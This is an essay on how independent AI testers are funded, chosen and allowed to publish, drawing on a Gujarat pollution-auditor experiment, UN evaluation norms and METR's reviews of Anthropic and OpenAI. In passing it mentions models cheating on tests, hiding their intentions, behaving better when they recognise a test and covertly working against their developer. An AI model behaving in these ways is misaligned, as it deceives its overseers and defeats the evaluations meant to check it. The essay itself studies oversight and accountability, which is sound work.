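FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned to test AI models. OpenAI funded it, but few people knew this when OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Even some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know. Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the time of the announcement.

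OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that it was holding back some problems as a check. It admitted that it should have insisted on being able to tell its contributors about the arrangement. Even readers who didn't suspect cheating could wonder what else was missing, because they learned about the funding only after seeing the score.

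Disclosure has improved since then. Epoch now publishes what OpenAI funded and which problems OpenAI can see. According to Brundage and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, requires testers to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. But contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 still define the terms of its agreements with testers as confidential. A tester that signed such a contract would presumably need OpenAI's permission to publish its fee.

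### An experiment with pollution auditors

Disclosing a payment to readers doesn't change how it affects the tester. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues (2013) tried changing the payment itself in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the regulator. The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

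In practice, factories shopped around for a convenient auditor. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

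- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that firm.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

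Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors there had reported 93 percent of factories as within the legal limit. The back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking too good:

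| Factories | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Had an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the new system, the assigned auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit, meaning between 75 and 100 percent of it, so false reporting did not end. But across all the pollutants, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as legal fell from 29 percent to about 5 percent.

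Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a factory the researchers had assigned to it than at one that had hired it. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the overall difference, and limiting their influence reduces that difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

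The share of readings within legal limits barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator rarely threatened to close a factory slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power over 70 percent of the time.

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the incentive itself had an effect. But all the assigned auditors switched to the new pay at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an unchecked auditor can keep the extra money and report the same figures.

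### How much of this applies to AI?

The Gujarat result is good evidence that the same auditor can report differently depending on who chooses, pays and checks it. It is harder to estimate how much the same changes would affect AI testing. There may be less false reporting to remove, because Gujarat's auditors often invented readings, while METR takes no fee and publishes its doubts about its own measurements.

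The back-checks also relied on a number that two teams could measure in the same way. AI testers have few such numbers, and METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating. A second tester might get a different result only because it made a different reasonable choice. Paying testers based on how closely their results agree could then encourage them to copy each other's methods, including the mistakes.

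Random assignment requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. In the first year, 42 firms audited the factories in the study. AI has far fewer testers, and many of them specialise, so a lottery could assign a biology group to test a model's hacking ability. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years when they need a long time to learn a client's affairs. This would suit AI better than a new draw for every model.

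The regulator's authority may be the hardest thing to reproduce. Factories had to accept the assigned auditor and could lose water and electricity if they didn't file an audit. Even so, roughly three in ten filed none in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty factories were among them. Where testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes its assigned tester can leave the scheme.

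Back-checks are the part most worth trying first. A second tester could repeat a random sample of the first one's tasks on the same model. This is easier in one way than in Gujarat, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, whereas a factory's emissions could change before the second visit. The second tester would also need access to the model, and the first would have to share its tasks and scoring rules. Brundage and colleagues already want auditors to document their methods well enough for others to reproduce them.

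### Shares, jobs and a small profession

A tester can refuse all company money and still employ someone who would gain from a favourable report. Many AI experts own shares in a frontier developer, often because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues note that such shares can be hard to sell quickly while the company is private. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit, but would let other team members do so if they disclosed it. Apollo's stricter rule excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer.

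Norm 5 covers direct responsibility but does not mention shares. Applied to AI, it would bar anyone who had designed a model, or had agreed to join the team running it, from testing that model. But someone who had worked on an unrelated product at the same company and still owned a million dollars of its shares could take part. UNDP's broader rule on vested interests comes closer to covering that case, at least for its own staff.

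METR's more general policy commits it to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing any that remain in the relevant report. A small organisation probably needs this flexibility, but it leaves METR to judge which conflicts are tolerable. The proposed rule for lead auditors is easier for outsiders to check because it depends on whether a person owns the shares.

Future jobs are harder to regulate, because a tester's hope of working for a developer leaves no record. UNDP's ban on rehiring its evaluation director affects one person every seven years, but a similar ban for all AI testers would affect most of a very small profession. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. They put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20.

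Testers and developers also recruit from the same group of people. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Good pay makes a developer's offer easier to turn down, though it may not match the value of the developer's shares. A lifetime ban would probably deter some of the best candidates from becoming testers. Excluding everyone who had worked for a developer would also remove many of the people who know how its systems work and where to look for problems.

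Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, but they would allow exceptions. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical job on the audit while someone else led it. They recognise that the lead auditor might then lead in name only, while a subcontractor did the real work. As one remedy, they suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

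A simpler rule would be enough for testers who are negotiating a job with the developer whose model they are testing. They should tell their employer and leave the project. This is a small burden and does not end anyone's career.

### Caps, pools and levies

Other industries limit how much of an auditor's yearly fees can come from one client, often to 10 or 15 percent. Such limits would be hard to meet in AI. METR names five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. If a tester charged five developers equal fees and had no other income, each would provide 20 percent. The tester would need seven such clients to get below 15 percent and ten to reach 10 percent.

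Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit. A tester could also find clients outside frontier AI or sell other services, but those services can create a new conflict of interest if a developer it tests also buys them. Free tokens would not count toward the limit unless someone assigned them a value.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund instead. Each large AI company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would choose and pay the testers. They put the capital spending of the top companies at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

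This would reproduce two parts of the Gujarat experiment, central payment and outside selection. The plan also calls for accrediting testers and rotating them after a set period. Both measures may be useful, but Gujarat's old system had versions of them, and they did not prevent false reporting. Random checks on the testers' work would probably add more protection than accreditation.

The fund would also need a secure income. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would provide the first money and bring the founding members together. If contributions stayed voluntary, companies that disliked the fund's choice of testers could stop paying. Although a single developer could not easily punish a tester, several together could weaken the whole fund.

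A compulsory levy would solve that problem, because a developer would have to pay whether or not it liked the findings. Of these options, it is the closest to the UN arrangement. Brundage and colleagues list levies among several possible models, along with payment by insurers, regulators or large business customers. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have good reason to want accurate audits. But they may care less about harm that their policies exclude, and Koivula and Tlaie expect the global scale of some AI risks to make insurance difficult.

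Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular model because there is very little evidence about how well the alternatives work. In January 2026 they called for progress towards one by the end of the year. The Gujarat experiment, some of the best evidence available, supports having someone other than the company both choose and pay the auditor. If a levy funded testing but each developer picked its own tester, developers would still have an incentive to shop for a lenient one.

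### What would UNDP's share buy?

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year and sets aside 0.3 percent for outside testing, the share that UNDP reserves for its central evaluation office. That $30 million would pay for 50 to 100 basic audits at the estimated $300,000 to $600,000 each. Three full audits a year would cost at most 0.018 percent of the developer's spending.

The money would be better spent on deeper audits and back-checks than on 50 basic audits of one company. If the 0.05 percent that Koivula and Tlaie propose applied to the whole $10 billion, it would come to $5 million, still enough for at least eight basic audits. Cost is therefore a poor reason for a large developer to refuse outside testing.

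A developer that set aside 0.3 percent of its spending for testing would have to spend between $100 million and $200 million a year to afford a single basic audit. A small developer that spent $20 million would have $60,000 for testing, at most a fifth of the price of a basic audit. Small UN agencies have the same problem funding their evaluation offices. A common fund could help by letting large developers pay for tests of small developers' models.

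The large developer's $30 million might also be hard to spend well. If each tester cost $500,000 a year, including salary and computing, the money would pay for 60 people. Five such developers could pay for 300, about as many specialists as the field employs now.

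## Who controls what a tester may publish?

A UN agency is expected to publish its evaluations even when management dislikes them. Under Standard 1.5 of UNEG's norms, each agency should have a disclosure policy that gives the public easy access to evaluation reports. The policy also covers evaluation plans, management responses and terms of reference, so a reader can check whether the evaluators skipped a question the agency set them.

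Agencies can make exceptions, for example to protect someone's private information. But the policy must state the conditions, and the governing body must agree to them in advance. The executive head cannot approve them in its place, as many of UNEG's other rules allow, so managers cannot invent a new reason for secrecy after reading an embarrassing draft. UNEG does not specify who decides whether a particular report meets the conditions, so management may still have some influence over that decision.

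Under Standard 1.4, management must reply formally to every evaluation and explain whether and why it agrees with each recommendation. If it agrees, it must list verifiable actions, with deadlines and who is responsible for each. The agency also needs a way to check that these actions happen. The governing body oversees this, except that management can oversee actions by its own units.

### Why can managers comment but not veto?

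UNEG expects evaluators to check their statements with the people who supplied the information. A manager who knows a figure is wrong can say so before it misleads anyone. But the evaluators decide what to change. Managers who still disagree can explain why in their public response, so readers can compare the two accounts.

If developers can veto publication, readers may have nothing to compare the published reports with. In a hypothetical example, outside testers examine 100 models and find serious problems in 20. The developers allow all 80 favourable reports and block 15 of the 20 unfavourable ones. Readers see 85 reports, of which only 5, about 6 percent, describe a serious problem. Every published report is accurate, but the true share of models with serious problems is 20 percent.

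A veto can also affect the reports that are published. A tester that knows the developer can block publication may soften a warning without being asked, because publishing a weaker warning seems better than publishing none.

### Four powers over a report

When a contract gives a developer "review and approval" of a report, it may be granting several powers at once:

- Correcting facts: the developer points out an error, and the tester decides whether to change the text.
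- Redacting secrets: the developer removes particular passages, such as details of how it trained the model, and the tester publishes the rest.
- Delaying: the developer holds the report back for a time, perhaps to fix a weakness that attackers could otherwise exploit.
- Blocking: the developer stops a report or one of its conclusions from appearing at all.

UNEG lets managers propose corrections but allows redactions only under conditions the governing body has agreed. It gives management no power to delay or block a report, and Norm 4 leaves publication to the head of evaluation.

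The powers to delay, block and redact a tester's report can be hard to separate in practice. Delaying a report until after a launch has the same effect as blocking it for anyone who wanted to know beforehand whether the launch was safe. If a developer redacts enough of the evidence, readers may be unable to assess the report's conclusion.

### What do OpenAI's contracts allow?

One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 lets testers use their results in non-commercial research but requires OpenAI's written approval before they publish anything. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. The excerpt does not limit OpenAI to those reasons for withholding approval, though other parts of the contract might.

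OpenAI also defines confidential information broadly, to include unreleased models, their outputs and any work that testers produce with them, so the definition can cover a tester's own findings. A version of a model counts as unreleased if the public does not have it on the proposed publication date. Launching a model therefore loosens the restriction on results from the released version, but not on results from a version without safeguards that customers never receive. Testers are most restricted before the launch, when a public warning could still affect the decision to release.

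Under another excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets. The excerpt also lets testers disclose what a law or court order requires, as long as they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned against relying on the test as formal oversight. An informal understanding may last for years, but it would be much harder to maintain if a finding threatened a launch.

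Even a review limited to confidentiality can remove information readers would want. When METR reviewed OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, it asked for clear criteria for rating a model as highly capable in a dangerous area. In a draft of its published account, METR (2025) compared OpenAI's final research paper with an earlier version to discuss how OpenAI had followed up. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers pre-release drafts confidential. METR did so, disclosed the edit and kept its conclusions. The comparison may not have mattered much, but it was evidence of how OpenAI had responded to criticism.

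### Anthropic's veto over METR's reviews

Anthropic writes reports on the risks from its own models and has asked METR to review several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that two Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. METR had to submit the review to Anthropic before publication, again with an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for confidential information. Anthropic made no changes.

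METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic's editorial control was mainly for redacting sensitive information, but that Anthropic also had a general veto over publication. METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic had the same veto over METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but did not redact any of it. METR says the process was still a pilot and that it wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

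Anthropic did allow METR to say publicly, at any stage, that it was working on these reviews. If a review had never appeared, people could have asked why. This gives Anthropic more reason not to use a veto, at least if someone is keeping track of the reviews.

METR's reviews also led Anthropic to revise its reports, which makes it harder to tell what METR originally thought of them. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor. For each of the 2026 reviews, METR published two versions, one on the report it first received and one that accounted for Anthropic's changes. The March update dropped 2 significant issues and 6 minor ones. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the earlier version.

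Anthropic's case on automated research, for example, relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but one had never directly answered the question. METR called this a significant issue with the presentation of the evidence in its original review. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error, so the updated review reports no issues with the presentation. Anyone reading only the update would learn of the mistake only from a footnote or the appendix.

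UNEG's list of documents to publish does not include drafts, so on this point METR is more open than the UN norms require.

Both versions of that review conclude that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research. To its credit, Anthropic did not block this criticism, though it could have. But that is weaker evidence of what the company would do if METR found a high risk in an unreleased model.

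### How did four companies agree to one report?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a different arrangement, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint assessment of risks from the AI agents they use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report covering all four.

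None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date and made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information. This part of the process was close to UN practice, because the companies could comment but METR decided what to change.

The companies had more power at earlier stages. They could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. Until a company approved some of its information for release, it could also leave without METR announcing it, an option METR calls "silent exit". Since the private reports came first, a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it and then withdraw. The four named companies stayed, but readers would not know if another had started and left.

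METR acknowledges that it depends on strong working relationships with companies and that this dependence affected both the design and the wording. It gives the silent exit and its relatively high bar for objecting to redactions as examples. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

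Cutting a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, as long as flattering claims have to meet the same standard. Avoiding comparisons between companies probably hurts readers more, since a customer or government may well want to know which company is more careful. But METR could not force anyone to take part, and some companies might have refused without the option to withdraw. UNDP's evaluators don't have to offer that option, because a country office cannot withdraw from an evaluation.

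| Arrangement | Correct facts | Redact secrets | Delay | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN central evaluation office | Managers comment; evaluators decide | Only on conditions the governing body agreed in advance | No | No |
| OpenAI's contract excerpts | Yes, as part of approval | Yes | In effect, since the excerpts set no deadline for approval | Yes |
| METR's 2026 reviews for Anthropic | Anthropic commented on drafts | Yes, and METR could disclose that it had happened | In effect, through the veto | Yes |
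| Frontier Risk Report | Companies commented; METR decided | Yes, for a company's own non-public information | No, only a week's notice | Not the public report, but a company could withdraw earlier |

Anthropic's approval has been fairly quick. METR submitted its sabotage review on 4 March 2026 and published it on 12 March. But a contract could remove the risk of a long delay by treating silence as consent after, say, ten business days. Before that deadline, the developer would have to name any passages it objected to.

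Anthropic has since accepted tighter limits on its control over what the METR staff working in its offices may publish. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes reports that it can still require certain redactions.

### Is a statement about redactions enough?

The companies removed some information from the Frontier Risk Report. METR writes at the start that, except where the text notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers cannot judge the removed passages themselves, so it helps to hear from someone who has seen them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a similar case for letting outsiders examine material that the company cannot publish and then share their evidence and conclusions.

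In its sabotage reviews, METR gives readers more detail about redactions. It considers what kind of information Anthropic removed from its report, whether the stated reason is right, whether the redaction is fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether the missing text affects any of METR's disagreements with the report. In 2025 it found that some redacted information was important to its own assessment, including how much more computing had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model. It recommended summarizing this information, and Anthropic added some details. In March 2026 it examined five redactions and accepted all of them on balance, but it suggested a more accurate label for one and thought Anthropic could publish part of another with little downside.

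This is much more useful than a general assurance because readers learn where the gaps are and roughly what is missing. But even a careful statement covers only the tester's conclusions, and a reader with a different question may need the omitted information. In the Frontier Risk Report, the companies removed interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not consider the removals important enough to qualify its statement. METR describes this judgement as subjective, and it concerned companies whose cooperation METR needs.

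The company may also have left relevant information out of its report. In the March 2026 review, METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published each piece of information it had shared only in private correspondence. A developer that can veto the whole review can also veto the statement about redactions.

A later case shows what such a statement could leave out. Anthropic wrote in a public report in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had also read the private version, which was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of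 1.97.

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, so a tester could have written that the omitted text did not change the conclusion. Readers would still have been too confident that the factor was below 2. METR had to describe the private estimate to correct this, and it needed permission to do so.

A redaction statement is therefore a reasonable second best when the developer has a real secret to protect. It does not replace the UN rule, because the developer still chooses what to remove and the tester can only comment on that choice.

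### Do developers have to reply to the findings?

OpenAI's handling of the gpt-oss review is the closest of these cases to a UN management response. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI gave reasons for those it declined, and it reported in the document accompanying the model that it had incorporated nine. METR's table lists eight as incorporated. OpenAI may have also counted the request for clear criteria, which METR considered only partially addressed.

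OpenAI also limited in advance what METR could recommend. Recommendations had to concern additional tests or ways of drawing out the model's dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. UNEG also wants realistic recommendations, but managers do not set limits on what a central evaluation office can recommend to them.

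OpenAI first replied to the recommendation about criteria by saying that it used a holistic process. When METR raised it again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Under UN rules, management could also have rejected this recommendation, but it would have had to give its reasons publicly. If management had accepted, it would have needed a deadline, and someone would have checked whether it met that deadline. METR did part of this work itself by publishing the exchange.

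Anthropic has mostly responded by revising its reports, sometimes with good results. During the 2025 review, METR asked how far training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic had indicated that the pressure was negligible, but it investigated further, found that this might be wrong, and changed parts of the report. However, readers cannot tell from a revised report which criticisms the company rejected, or why. METR's paired reviews help, because any issue that remains in the updated version is one Anthropic's changes had not resolved.

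The excerpts that OpenAI published do not require it to answer a tester's findings in public, and METR's accounts of its work with Anthropic mention no such duty. Adding one would take little effort. A developer could agree to publish a dated reply to each recommendation alongside the tester's report, with reasons for anything it rejected. The developer would then have less reason to ask for a veto, because it could publicly dispute any finding it thought was wrong.

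## Can evaluators work inside the organisation they assess?

UNDP's evaluators already work inside the organisation they assess, in an Independent Evaluation Office that UNDP calls "a functionally independent unit within UNDP". UNEG's norms require separation from management, which an office inside the organisation can have. AI testers had mostly worked outside the companies whose models they tested, but in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI started to bring some of them in.

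### Why is an internal office enough for the UN?

Brundage and colleagues do not consider a company's internal audit unit independent enough on its own. Such a unit closely resembles UNDP's evaluation office, since in both, employees judge their own employer's work. The two differ in the body that oversees them.

UNDP's evaluation director answers to the Executive Board, which approves the office's programme and budget. The Board's members are governments that fund UNDP's work or receive it, and none makes a profit from a flattering report. A company's internal auditors may also report to a board, but that board represents shareholders, who usually gain when a product launches on time. UNDP also publishes its evaluations, whereas companies normally keep internal audits private.

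The Board is not perfectly neutral, because a government that helped to run a programme may prefer a favourable report on it. The evidence that Board control matters is also thin, since the small comparison by Eckhard and colleagues found no significant effect of who controlled the office. UNEG also lets an office answer to the executive head alone, which would put it in much the same position as the internal audit unit that Brundage and colleagues consider insufficient.

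### UNDP's regional advisers

UNDP's regional evaluation advisers work even closer to the programmes. They work with the senior managers responsible for results in a region, but report to the director of the evaluation office. They can help check a country office's evaluation plans and find qualified consultants, which may make it a little harder for that office to hire someone lenient. They can also manage evaluations that the central evaluation office leads.

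Advisers may use lessons from past evaluations to help draft a new country programme. An adviser who later manages an evaluation of that programme would be judging a plan they helped shape. Norm 5 probably allows this, since it excludes only people who were directly responsible for the design. An adviser may also hope for a post in the regional bureau, since UNDP's policy bars the director from returning to UNDP but sets no such limit for advisers.

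Reporting to the evaluation director still protects advisers. A regional manager who dislikes an adviser's work has to take it up with the director, who does not work for that manager. Outside testers in a developer's office similarly report to their own employer. But UNDP's director can support an adviser without losing access to the region, while the head of a testing organisation may have to worry about whether the developer will invite it back.

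### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and flatly concludes that METR is not.

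Anthropic announced in October that a team of six METR employees had started work. They can use Anthropic's internal tools, and the company can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. METR already had some experience of such work, having drawn on an embedded red-teaming exercise (a simulated attack on a company's defences) for its report on four developers that spring.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. One is the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

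METR takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, which doesn't exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but the people running the project may care a great deal about keeping it.

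### Four assessors at OpenAI

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, the company named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information from what they publish and ask them to delay it. Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in some detail, and these are quite different from METR's at Anthropic:

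| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | "Ongoing" | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Safety commitments, incidents, models and training | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
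| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR would set its own priorities within it. In November, the two organisations had only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

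Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. UNEG would probably call it internal consulting, which it distinguishes from evaluation. Goodfire's work may still be valuable, but it doesn't count as an outside check in the way Apollo's might.

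### What do the terms leave to OpenAI?

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most complete terms. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but a UN head of evaluation does not need management's approval to pick a team.

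Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee. The committee will receive the unredacted findings.

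The public will learn much less, because Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's worst known incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, started during internal use. If Transluce found signs of something similar in an internal model, it could tell the committee but not OpenAI's customers or the next company at risk.

Apollo has a different restriction. It cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some rule of this kind is reasonable, since an engineer may be guessing or may have misunderstood the question. UNDP also tells its evaluators not to rest a finding solely on evidence that nobody can disclose or verify. But UNDP's evaluators look for a second source and do not need management to confirm what staff said. OpenAI's rule gives the company some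 control over testimony about itself. Apollo can at least reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such conditions as an essential part of the pilot. Explaining them makes readers less likely to mistake a restricted study for a complete one, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

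Neither Amodei's pledge nor Transluce's list of terms covers early termination. "Ongoing" could mean several years or as long as Anthropic likes. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has over it at any time. Doing so would be embarrassing after such a public promise, and for now that may be METR's best protection.

OpenAI's terms also fall short of an earlier promise. Mowshowitz writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilots because they involve credible partners and OpenAI accepted them voluntarily. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

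### What can an insider find out?

The main argument for letting testers in is that testing a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on things a tester cannot see by running the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every copy in use and how staff react to a warning.

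Apollo's third reason is that models may recognise a test and behave better during it. An insider can read records of the model's ordinary work, where there may be no test to recognise. Apollo would get some of the evaluation work if developers accepted its argument, but the argument doesn't depend on Apollo's good faith.

METR's work on Anthropic that autumn gives some idea of what deeper access adds. METR read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. A tester with ten days of API access would have struggled to judge whether they had.

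Readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Giving evaluators greater access may therefore leave the public having to take more of their work on trust.

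METR also could not resolve every question with the internal evidence. Much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain. An evaluator's sympathies can bias an assessment most when the evidence is this ambiguous, because a lenient reading may be about as defensible as a strict one.

### Are embedded testers like bank examiners?

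Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work full-time in the offices of large American banks. The comparison describes the team's access well, but it also raises the long-standing worry that examiners can grow too close to the banks.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that the New York Fed's supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and that staff were often afraid to speak up. Some interviewees thought that examiners based at a bank came to adopt the bank's point of view.

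A later dispute suggests the problem may have continued. In 2012, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy, and she had secretly recorded many hours of meetings. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds. If her account is right, the pressure came from her own employer, so an outside reporting line helps only if the people who receive the reports are willing to hear bad news.

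These cases became known because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often familiarity makes an examiner lenient. They also do not show that the same examiners would have done better working off-site, with less information.

METR differs most from bank examiners in its powers. American examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, and obstructing them is a crime. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their agencies can order it to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. METR's team can look at what Anthropic agreed to show it, and has no power to stop a training run or a release.

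Legal powers do not guarantee effective supervision, though. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors knew about many of the bank's problems and had the power to act, but did not push hard enough to get them fixed.

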